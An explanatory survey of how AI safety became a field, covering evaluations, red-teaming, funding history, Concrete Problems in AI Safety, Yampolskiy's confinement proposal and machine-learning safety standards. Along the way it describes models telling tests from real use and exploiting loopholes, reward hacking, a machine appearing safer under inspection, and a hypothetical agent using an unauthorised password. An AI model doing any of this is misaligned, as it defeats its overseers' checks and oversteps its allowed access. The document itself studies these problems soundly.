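# AI safety institutes and AI safety engineering: how the field and its organisations formed

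## What AI safety means and who works on it

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm can come from misuse, as when a person uses a system to write thousands of convincing fraud messages, or from a malfunction, as when a medical chatbot invents a dosage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, describes a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm in either way. Researchers disagree about how much more the term should cover. The report's first edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the second edition left out.

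Alignment is the narrower aim of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A familiar failure is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or harmful. This can happen without any developer intending it, because companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. An aligned model can also be unsafe. A model that helps a user with a cyberattack on request is aligned with that user but unsafe for everybody else, so it matters whose intentions count. According to Bengio and colleagues, these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

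Much of the current work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" distinguishes them from narrow systems that only play chess or rank search results, for example. In December 2026, one example of a frontier model is GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The set of frontier models changes quickly. Bengio and colleagues listed GPT-5 among the leading language systems in February 2026, and by the end of the year OpenAI had several stronger models.

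### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers (the weights) that developers adjust through training. Programmers do not code its abilities by hand, and even the developer often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. This largely explains why testing takes up so much of the field's effort. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six stages, which overlap in practice, and safety work can be done at every stage.

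| Stage | What the developer does | Where safety work can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans text, images and other material, much of it from the internet | Removing harmful content and dangerous knowledge from the data |
| Pre-training | Trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | Testing unfinished versions for early signs of dangerous abilities |
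| Post-training | Refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, and testing between rounds |
| System integration | Joins the model to a chat interface, web access and other software | Adding filters, and limiting what the system can reach |
| Deployment | Opens the system to staff, customers or the public | Testing before release, and deciding whether to release at all |
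| Monitoring and updates | Tracks use and revises the system | Detecting misuse and repairing weak protections |

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can build one, and anyone else who wants to examine an unreleased model needs the builder's cooperation. Outside testers may examine either a model or a whole system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and web access. Some of the protections are in the surrounding software, so a tester who examines only the model can get a different result from one who examines the product.

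How a company releases a model also matters. A company that keeps the weights private and offers the model over the internet can later add a filter or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, users can run their own copies and remove its protections. Companies may also use a model internally before they sell it, so a test done before the public launch can still come after the first real use.

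### Tests and safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The British government's institute, UK AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, the AI Security Institute since), published one on 1 December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network of a fictional company that carries out sensitive commercial research. They gave each model the single objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

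Some of the test conditions favoured the models. The institute's staff had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. However, larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the performance. The institute asked readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That describes the models' skill reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what would happen in a real company with a staffed security team. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped to review the network's design, cautioned against reading the test as such a guide.

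In another kind of evaluation, called an uplift study, researchers compare people who attempt a task with a model's help against people who have only other resources, such as the internet. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps, which testing the model alone cannot provide.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before release, by its developer or an outside body. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so the companies released them with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown that the models would help a novice succeed, and the companies themselves decided how to respond to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues also report that pre-deployment testing has become less reliable. Models more often distinguish tests from real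 use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. One example is a filter that blocks requests and answers about making weapons. Because any single safeguard can fail, developers increasingly combine several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes such layers across training, deployment and later monitoring. Someone seeking weapons instructions might first meet a model trained to refuse, then a filter that catches the answer if the refusal fails, then staff who notice a pattern of suspicious requests on the account. The layers help most when they fail for different reasons, because otherwise a single trick of phrasing could defeat both the refusal and the filter.

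Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failure. A red team might reword a forbidden request until the model answers it; practitioners call the successful prompt a jailbreak. The developer can then train the model to recognise the trick, or change the filter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, citing the annual report of the government department that then housed the institute. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search may only mean that the team ran out of time or ideas.

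### Four kinds of organisation

Government institutes are taxpayer-funded technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI and study its risks, usually without regulatory powers. The oldest, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its more than 100 technical staff monitor AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and work on remedies such as safeguards and alignment. Ministers moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office in the summer of 2026, when they broke up the science and technology department, according to the UK government's July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

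Independent evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test an outside developer's models or audit its practices. Philanthropic donors support some, and others charge fees. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, relies mainly on donations. It began in 2022 as ARC Evals and was among the first outside groups to examine major language models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

Company safety teams study or reduce the risks of their employer's own AI models. The employer funds them from the same budget as the models. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, has such a team. These teams can work on a model while it is still in training, which outsiders seldom can, but their employer wants to sell the model.

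University groups do research and train students, mostly on grants from charitable foundations and public research funders. One well-known group is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Academics led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016 with support from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving.

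People move between these organisations, and some hold roles in more than one. UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded a company that sells AI safety and security services, and chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board.

### Before 2014

A decade earlier almost none of this existed. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005, did little technical research. It worked mainly on the long-term risks facing humanity, which its members called macrostrategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013. Its researchers studied how an idealised reasoning agent should make decisions and paid little attention to deep learning,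 the technique behind today's frontier models. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two institutes together spent $1.75 million in 2014 and accounted for nearly all the work in the field. Their combined spending was less than one per cent of what it now costs to develop a single leading AI system. The work was philosophical and mathematical partly because there were no general-purpose models like today's to evaluate or red-team. Larger dedicated funding began with the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in its first round and was, by the institute's account, the first peer-reviewed programme of its type.

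The 2014 figure depends heavily on what one counts. AI Impacts included only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk (the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) from machines far more intelligent than people. It left out computer scientists who were already working on ways to verify, audit or control software for other reasons. If they belong to the field, it is older and much larger than the $1.75 million estimate, and harder to distinguish from the rest of computer science. Whether AI safety is a distinct discipline with its own methods and standards or a new application of older ones affects whose judgement should count when somebody declares a system safe.

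Each kind of organisation can do things the others cannot. A company can test a model at any point in its development, and can decide on its own to release it whatever the tests have found. UK AISI has no product to sell and can draw on the state's expertise, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and so depends on the company's goodwill.

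## How AI safety gained organisations, money and a research agenda, 2014 to 2023

In 2014 the people who worried about advanced AI had a handful of small institutes and a new book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could cause a disaster without malice. In his best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up every resource it can reach, including those that people need to live. A machine-learning researcher who found this convincing would still not have known what to work on. The field also had very little money and few respected computer scientists willing to speak for it.

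### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, which began work in 2014, held its first conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organisers included all three founders of DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. Much of the programme concerned ordinary policy questions, such as the effect of AI on jobs and who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. One afternoon session covered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people. Bostrom and Elon Musk both spoke in that session.

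An open letter followed within days. According to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), its signatories argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that had supported the conference, counted more than 70 early signatories, including DeepMind's founders, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers. With those names on the letter, critics could no longer describe the subject as a worry of philosophers who had never built anything. But the letter committed nobody to any particular action, and its wording was broad enough for people with quite different fears to sign. The conference also produced a list of research priorities covering technical, legal and economic problems, according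 to CRASSH's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million the same month for a worldwide research programme. The institute used the money to launch its 2015 grant programme. The first round alone committed nearly four times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together had spent in 2014, and it gave computer scientists at ordinary universities a reason to apply.

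### Five problems that researchers could test

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned some of these general priorities into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in San Juan. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had proposed a field of "AI safety engineering" some years earlier, but Amodei and colleagues wrote for people who trained neural networks, in the vocabulary they used.

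*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Accidents can arise because the designer specified the wrong goal, because it is impractical to check the system against the right goal often, or because the system learns badly from limited experience. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It illustrates each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

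| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The stated goal covers one task and ignores everything else nearby | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose of the reward | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check the system's work often enough | It should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can seldom ask the owners |
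| Safe exploration | Some of the trials in trial and error do serious damage | While experimenting with mopping, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training, and the system does not notice | It cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked in a factory |

The vase problem is technically harder than it looks. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but a robot could damage many other things in an office, and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. In the simplest version, the robot loses more reward the further the office's present state *s*ᵢ is from its starting state *s*₀, as measured by a distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀). But a person who moves a chair also increases that distance, so the robot would have a reason to stop people from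 moving chairs. A better baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, but this has a different problem, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

Amodei and colleagues also considered a penalty on "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent's possible actions give it over its future surroundings. Empowerment is measured in bits of information, so an agent's control over a two-position button counts as only one bit, even if the button cuts the electricity to a million homes. They described these failures and invited others to find better measures.

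Statisticians had studied distributional shift for longer. Let *p*₀ be the distribution of situations in training and *p*\* the distribution in use. Suppose the frequency of the inputs *x* changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers *y* stays the same, so that *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). A developer can then weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), which makes examples count for more if they are more common in use than in training. This correction becomes very unreliable when the two settings differ greatly. Amodei and colleagues worried more that nobody can test whether the relation stays the same without correct answers from the new setting, so a system could fail without warning.

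Other researchers soon built tests from the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* presents a set of small worlds made of squares, one for each of several safety problems. In the world for side effects, an agent must reach a goal with a box in its way. It earns reward only for reaching the goal, but the researchers also keep a separate score, which falls by 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can no longer move it. An agent that earns full reward but a poor score has caused an irreversible side effect. A grid with one box is much simpler than an office, but it lets research groups compare their methods on the same task.

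Historians of the field disagree slightly about where this agenda came from. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents it as the technical form of concerns about human extinction that Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had raised. This is partly true, since reward hacking generalises "wireheading", a problem MIRI had studied in which a machine tampers with its own reward. But for safe exploration and distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues drew on a large existing literature in machine learning. They also wrote that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation, so an engineer could take up the agenda without any opinion about superintelligence. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016) introduced the five problems to the public with the same household accidents.

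Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents, listing privacy, fairness, security and deliberate misuse as related subjects and leaving them to others. Their definition of an accident does not cover a criminal getting weapons instructions from a model that follows the request, although preventing this now takes up much of the effort in pre-deployment testing.

### A university centre and one dominant donor

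The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in the same year, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. It allowed students to pursue doctorates on the subject in a leading computer science department. Russell and his colleagues favoured machines that remain uncertain about what people want. In one of their methods, the robot treats its given reward as evidence of what the designer actually wants and acts cautiously where that evidence is ambiguous. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions that this approach has shown promising results in avoiding side effects, though only on toy problems.

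Open Philanthropy soon became by far the largest donor. Its annual giving to technical AI safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 increase came from a single award of $30 million, which Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a two-year-old non-profit. The award was payable at $10 million a year for three years. If only the first instalment is counted, the 2017 total is about $23 million, still more than three times the 2016 figure.

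Not all of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was for safety work. *OpenAI — General Support*, the grant record published by Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, notes that most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance AI research in general. Open Philanthropy was also buying influence. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

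The older institutes received much less. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records an award of just under $2 million in the same month, a fifteenth of OpenAI's. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. The year before, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000, because its staff doubted the value of MIRI's mathematical approach and found the quality of its research hard to judge. When one donor supplies most of the money, its staff's doubts can hold back a line of research. Open Philanthropy later funded policy work too, giving $55 million in 2019 to found a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University.

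Whether the OpenAI grant reduced danger or added to it is still in dispute. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that this kind of philanthropy was driving the AI research agenda and helping to create a race to build harmful systems. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with the money available, supplied many of the field's donors and recruits. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, is the obvious example for Gebru's argument. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a contributor who had consulted Karnofsky saw almost no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it more likely that it would have had to raise its next funds sooner. Another participant replied that this was the wrong test, because OpenAI might have started but run out of money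 before it achieved enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. Neither view can be proved, but the second is the more serious consideration for a donor, because the grant ran through the years before Microsoft's investment.

### Redwood, Anthropic and the FTX collapse

At the start of 2021 the field was still small and had no conference of its own. *AI Development for the Public Interest (2021)* calls it a nascent research community with regular workshops at the large machine-learning conferences. By then large language models had made it likely that powerful AI would come from scaling up neural networks, and researchers wanted to experiment on such models directly.

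Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, began in 2021 and came to specialise in AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in its first year and $10.7 million in its second. In the same year that Redwood began, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic as a company. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The founders meant to build leading models themselves and study safety on them, which required far more money than charities could supply, so they had to find investors and paying customers.

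In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened a charitable body called the Future Fund, which briefly became another source of money for AI safety. By August it had made $18.7 million in named grants for this work, and one estimate that includes other payments is about $32 million. Redwood received $6.6 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to give money back.

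The loss was severe for organisations that had hired staff because they were promised a grant. The field kept growing because other donors remained. The Survival and Flourishing Fund raised its annual grants from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy still funded Redwood in 2023, but gave it about half as much as the year before. The collapse also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, with which Bankman-Fried had closely associated himself. Gebru's article appeared a month later, while the movement was under scrutiny for the connection.

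### Counting the growth

In 2026 an independent writer compiled a dataset of 323 documented events and 129 actors to trace the field's development from 2005 to June 2026. Each row holds one fact, such as a founding, a grant or a publication, with its year, research direction, source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler took new organisations from an earlier study of the field's growth, research milestones from a published review of technical work, and policy events from official documents. The compiler also went back several times to fill gaps in recent years. A separate series counts preprints that contain phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once.

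Work on foundations and strategy, which includes most of the philosophy, made up 67 per cent of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026. Technical safety work rose to about 60 per cent. The early percentage is based on only nine events, so one missing paper could change it by several points. But the direction of change fits what happened to the oldest institutes in 2024, when the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy.

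The dataset lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and 7 founded in 2025. Many of the new organisations had one to five people and a single specialism, such as interpreting a model's internal workings. The compiler warns that event counts partly reflect how much data was collected, and that recent years were covered in much more detail than those before 2015. This warning applies strongly to the 2024 record, because small groups from that year still have websites and staff, while a three-person project from 2012 may have left no trace. The preprint count depends less on how thoroughly the compiler searched, and it also grew rapidly, from 351 papers in 2021 to 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. Some of that increase must come from researchers applying a fashionable label to work they would have done anyway.

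Governments began funding AI safety on a large scale around 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Over the whole period, individual grants add up to about $415 million from philanthropy and $339 million from governments. The compiler concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, which may be right for yearly amounts. The government total includes budgets that were announced but not necessarily spent, such as the first £100 million for the British institute. The table omits almost all of what companies pay their own safety researchers, since its only corporate grants come from a $9.2 million industry fund. An account of the field based on grants will therefore overstate the importance of donors and governments and understate that of employers.

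### The field as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton explain the growth in social terms. They call AI safety an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its central ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. According to CITP, the Princeton centre where they worked, the argument rests on an analysis of four sites where the community forms and renews itself. Their study appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) introduces the issue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

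- **Online community-building.** People find the subject through web forums and career advice. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed describes 80,000 Hours, a careers website that ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglect. Its advisers placed AI risk high on all three and listed jobs in which to work on it.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when AI will reach given abilities. A short estimate makes the work urgent, and people who disagree about much else can still argue over the same dates.
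- **Research papers.** Much of the research circulates on forums without peer review. Others build on it within days, which is fast, but an error can spread just as quickly.
- **Prize competitions.** Donors offer money for answers to questions that members of the community have chosen. Outsiders can enter, but they have to accept the question.

The method was ethnographic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* describes how the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and competitions, and Ahmed also mentions interviews. This is a good way to learn how members recruit one another and what they take for granted. Ahmed says that when the team began looking for people doing AI safety work in 2022, it started from the FTX Future Fund. This is a weakness, because a donor committed to effective altruism will mostly support people close to effective altruism. A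 search that begins with its grants is therefore likely to find a close-knit community whether or not the wider field is one.

Many people came to work on AI safety by other routes. *Concrete Problems*, three of whose six authors were Google employees, justified the research by the needs of machine learning. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies offered high salaries to compete for safety staff; Ahmed herself mentions $400,000 as a possible salary for alignment work at Anthropic. Governments had their own reasons. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI covered civil rights and disruption to jobs as well as biological weapons. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for different groups to cooperate under it without agreeing on what it means.

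Ahmed and colleagues, however, argue that members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, so new hiring and public money may spread its ideas further instead of replacing them. Some evidence supports this view too. The same careers website came to advertise posts at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to a $20 million safety programme at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science. Settling the matter would require knowing how many people held these views before an employer or ministry hired them, and nobody has published such a count.

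Critics still use this account. *Whose Safety? (2026)* relies on it to describe a dynamic but insular community that grew up mainly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is more sympathetic and argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Both descriptions fit the forums and institutes of the 2010s better than they fit the field after 2023, when several thousand papers a year used its vocabulary.

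One method from AI safety research spread well beyond the field. Amodei and colleagues had asked how a system could learn from human judgements that are too expensive to collect often. In 2017 Christiano and others published the method, which trains one model to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer, then uses its predictions as the reward for training another. Developers of commercial chatbots adopted versions of it because it made their products more useful. The number of preprints on it and related techniques rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and many of the engineers who use it would not describe their work as AI safety.

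## Three meanings of AI safety engineering

People use the name "AI safety engineering" for three kinds of work on different machines. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy proposed it in 2011 as a new science for controlling machines that might become more intelligent than people. Engineers of cars, aircraft and medical devices use it for making these products safe when they contain machine learning. It also fits the work of staff at frontier developers and government institutes who build evaluations, monitoring, safeguards and secure test environments.

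Two examples of failures help distinguish these meanings. In the first, a self-driving car's camera software misidentifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the car drives into the junction. In the second, somebody asks an agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task) to repair a failing program. The agent finds an administrator's password and changes a database unrelated to the repair.

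| | Yampolskiy's proposal | Safety-critical engineering | Frontier practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in view | A future machine that can redesign itself | A product with a stated purpose, such as a car | A general-purpose model and the software around it |
| Hazard | People lose control for good, and may die out | Injury or death after a wrong output | Misuse by users, and harmful actions by the model |
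| Accepted evidence | A proof that outsiders can check | A documented argument with tests and development records behind it | Results of evaluations and red-teaming, and logs of real use |
| Who does the work | Computer scientists and mathematicians | Manufacturers' safety engineers and outside assessors | Research engineers and security specialists |

### Yampolskiy's new science

Yampolskiy began by criticising machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral judgement. He wrote that most papers in the field argued over which moral code to install, such as a Kantian or a utilitarian one. People disagree about ethics, so no code could satisfy everybody. Copying human behaviour would not help either, since people sometimes behave immorally. He wanted safe, law-abiding machines that would have no moral questions to decide.

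When Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed him, he compared this to product design, where the test is whether a system strictly follows its formal specification. His example was a military drone that may locate possible targets on its own but needs a person to decide to fire.

The stop sign example shows a limit of this idea. Traffic law already requires the car to stop, so there is no moral question to settle. But nobody can formally specify how a stop sign looks in every possible photograph, so engineers train a neural network to recognise one. A car can perfectly follow the rule of stopping whenever its software reports a stop sign and still drive past a sign the software misreads. The agent's offence is easier to specify, because it used a password that nobody had given it.

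For more capable machines, Yampolskiy proposed confinement, which means sealing the machine in an environment where it can exchange information with the outside only through authorised channels. Its keepers would ask it only "safe questions", each reviewed beforehand by trained "AI safety engineers". For example, a scientist with two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the machine which to try first. The answer fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would waste only three years. Confinement this strict would have kept the agent out of the database, but an agent limited to one-bit answers could not have repaired the program.

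His grand challenge was to develop safety mechanisms for machines that improve themselves. A mechanism in the first version would have to keep working after thousands of redesigns without human help, and each version should ideally produce a proof of its own safety. Proof matters because even small risks accumulate over many redesigns. If a mechanism has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving a thousand redesigns is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving five thousand is below 1 per cent.

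*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) discusses one reason a proof of safety may be impossible. Suppose a machine will build a successor only after proving that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor takes an action only after proving it safe, using the same mathematical system. The first machine must therefore show that any safety claim *P* is true if the system proves it. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can show this only for claims it can already prove. The machine would therefore have to check all the successor's actions in advance, which it could hardly do if the successor were much more capable.

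The 2012 article also changed the proposal. Yampolskiy had quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live well alongside far more capable machines as long as the machines obeyed the law. Yampolskiy and Fox called this mistaken, because the state could not punish a machine more powerful than itself, and the machine would need nothing that people could offer in trade. It could probably also outwit any rule, so it would have to want to cooperate from the beginning. This brought the proposal much closer to machine ethics, since somebody would again have to decide which values the machine should have.

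By the time of the interview, Yampolskiy thought that fully autonomous machines could never be safe and that safety engineering would at best delay the problems, so he had little hope that anyone would meet his grand challenge. He had also criticised machine ethics as purely philosophical, but he later said in Daily Philosophy's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI* that much of his own work "ends up looking like philosophy".

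### Why AI is hard to verify

In August 2014 MIRI described the difficulty in terms closer to ordinary engineering. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Testers cannot try every situation because the number of combinations grows too quickly; thirty yes-or-no conditions give more than a billion. Engineers of autonomous aircraft had already faced this problem. MIRI quoted a 2010 US Air Force report which found that developers could build highly autonomous systems but lacked the methods to certify them.

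Generality makes verification harder still. The maker of a driving system can at least list roads, weather and speeds. But people will use a general-purpose machine in ways its makers did not foresee, so nobody can write a complete specification or build a test that resembles every use. MIRI also described a hazard that ordinary software does not have. A machine that models its programmers might pursue its goals by choosing actions that make it look safer under inspection than it is. This was speculation in 2014, but it is less so now that Bengio and colleagues have reported models distinguishing tests from real use.

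MIRI divided potentially helpful research into two types. Verification-directed work extends existing tools, such as programs that check software mathematically. Requirements-directed work involves working out what people would want from such a machine and building small mathematical models of it. MIRI mostly chose requirements-directed work, partly because few others were doing it. It also conceded that a formal proof is only very strong evidence, since its assumptions may be wrong. This claim is weaker and more realistic than Yampolskiy's original demand.

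### Machine learning in cars, aircraft and medical devices

Safety-critical engineering is much older than either proposal. SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety of computer systems, dates from 1979. Engineers in this field start from a particular product and work out how it could injure people, which they call hazard analysis. They then reduce those risks to a tolerable level, without expecting to prove that an accident is impossible.

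Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, observed that safety standards such as ISO 26262, which covers electronics in cars, had not evolved to include machine learning. These standards suit software that programmers write to a specification. A neural network can misread a stop sign even when every chip works and every line of code is correct, because the fault can lie in the weights that training produced.

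In the same year, SAFECOMP added a Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), which first met in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. SAFECOMP held the ninth workshop in Valencia on 22 September 2026.

One detailed method comes from the University of York. Its researchers published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, in 2021. The method has six stages, which for the stop sign would go roughly as follows:

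1. **Scope.** Engineers define the component's job in the car, such as recognising stop signs early enough for the car to brake.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the job into measurable targets, for instance a maximum rate of missed signs at 50 metres in rain.
3. **Data.** They collect images and justify the choice, showing that these include worn, tilted and partly hidden signs.
4. **Learning.** They train the network and record why they chose that design.
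5. **Verification.** They test it on images that its developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install it and check that it still meets its targets in the whole vehicle.

At each stage the engineers write down their argument and their evidence, which then go into the safety case for the vehicle.

Verification can require a lot of data. Suppose engineers want 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than a proportion *p* of signs. If it misses none in *n* independent tests, they need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. To show that the rate is below one miss in 100,000, they need about 300,000 tests without a miss. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real driving. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds in which the car may drive itself. They can restrict the domain when they lack evidence,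 for example by keeping the car off snowy roads.

Several documents now guide this work. None of them is a law, though regulators and customers can ask a company to follow one.

| Document | Subject | First published | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, especially driverless vehicles | April 2020 | Third edition, March 2023 |
| AMLAS | Machine-learning components | 2021 | Voluntary guidance |
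| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | January 2024 | Current; a successor is in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in series-production road vehicles | December 2024 | In force, but marked for revision |

UL 4600 requires a safety case but sets no fixed number of test miles. A company may choose its own evidence as long as it can defend the choice. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the original drafting.

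ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It distinguishes three uses of AI. A neural network may perform the safety function itself, for example by recognising a stop sign and triggering the brakes. Conventional equipment may guard a machine that AI controls, as when a radar brake stops the car regardless of the camera software's output. Engineers may also use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI. Engineers can verify the radar brake by older methods, but it may not help at an empty junction that another car is about to enter.

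TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko Digital. Its successor, TS 22440, is to set requirements. The comment period on a draft of its third part, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed in April 2026.

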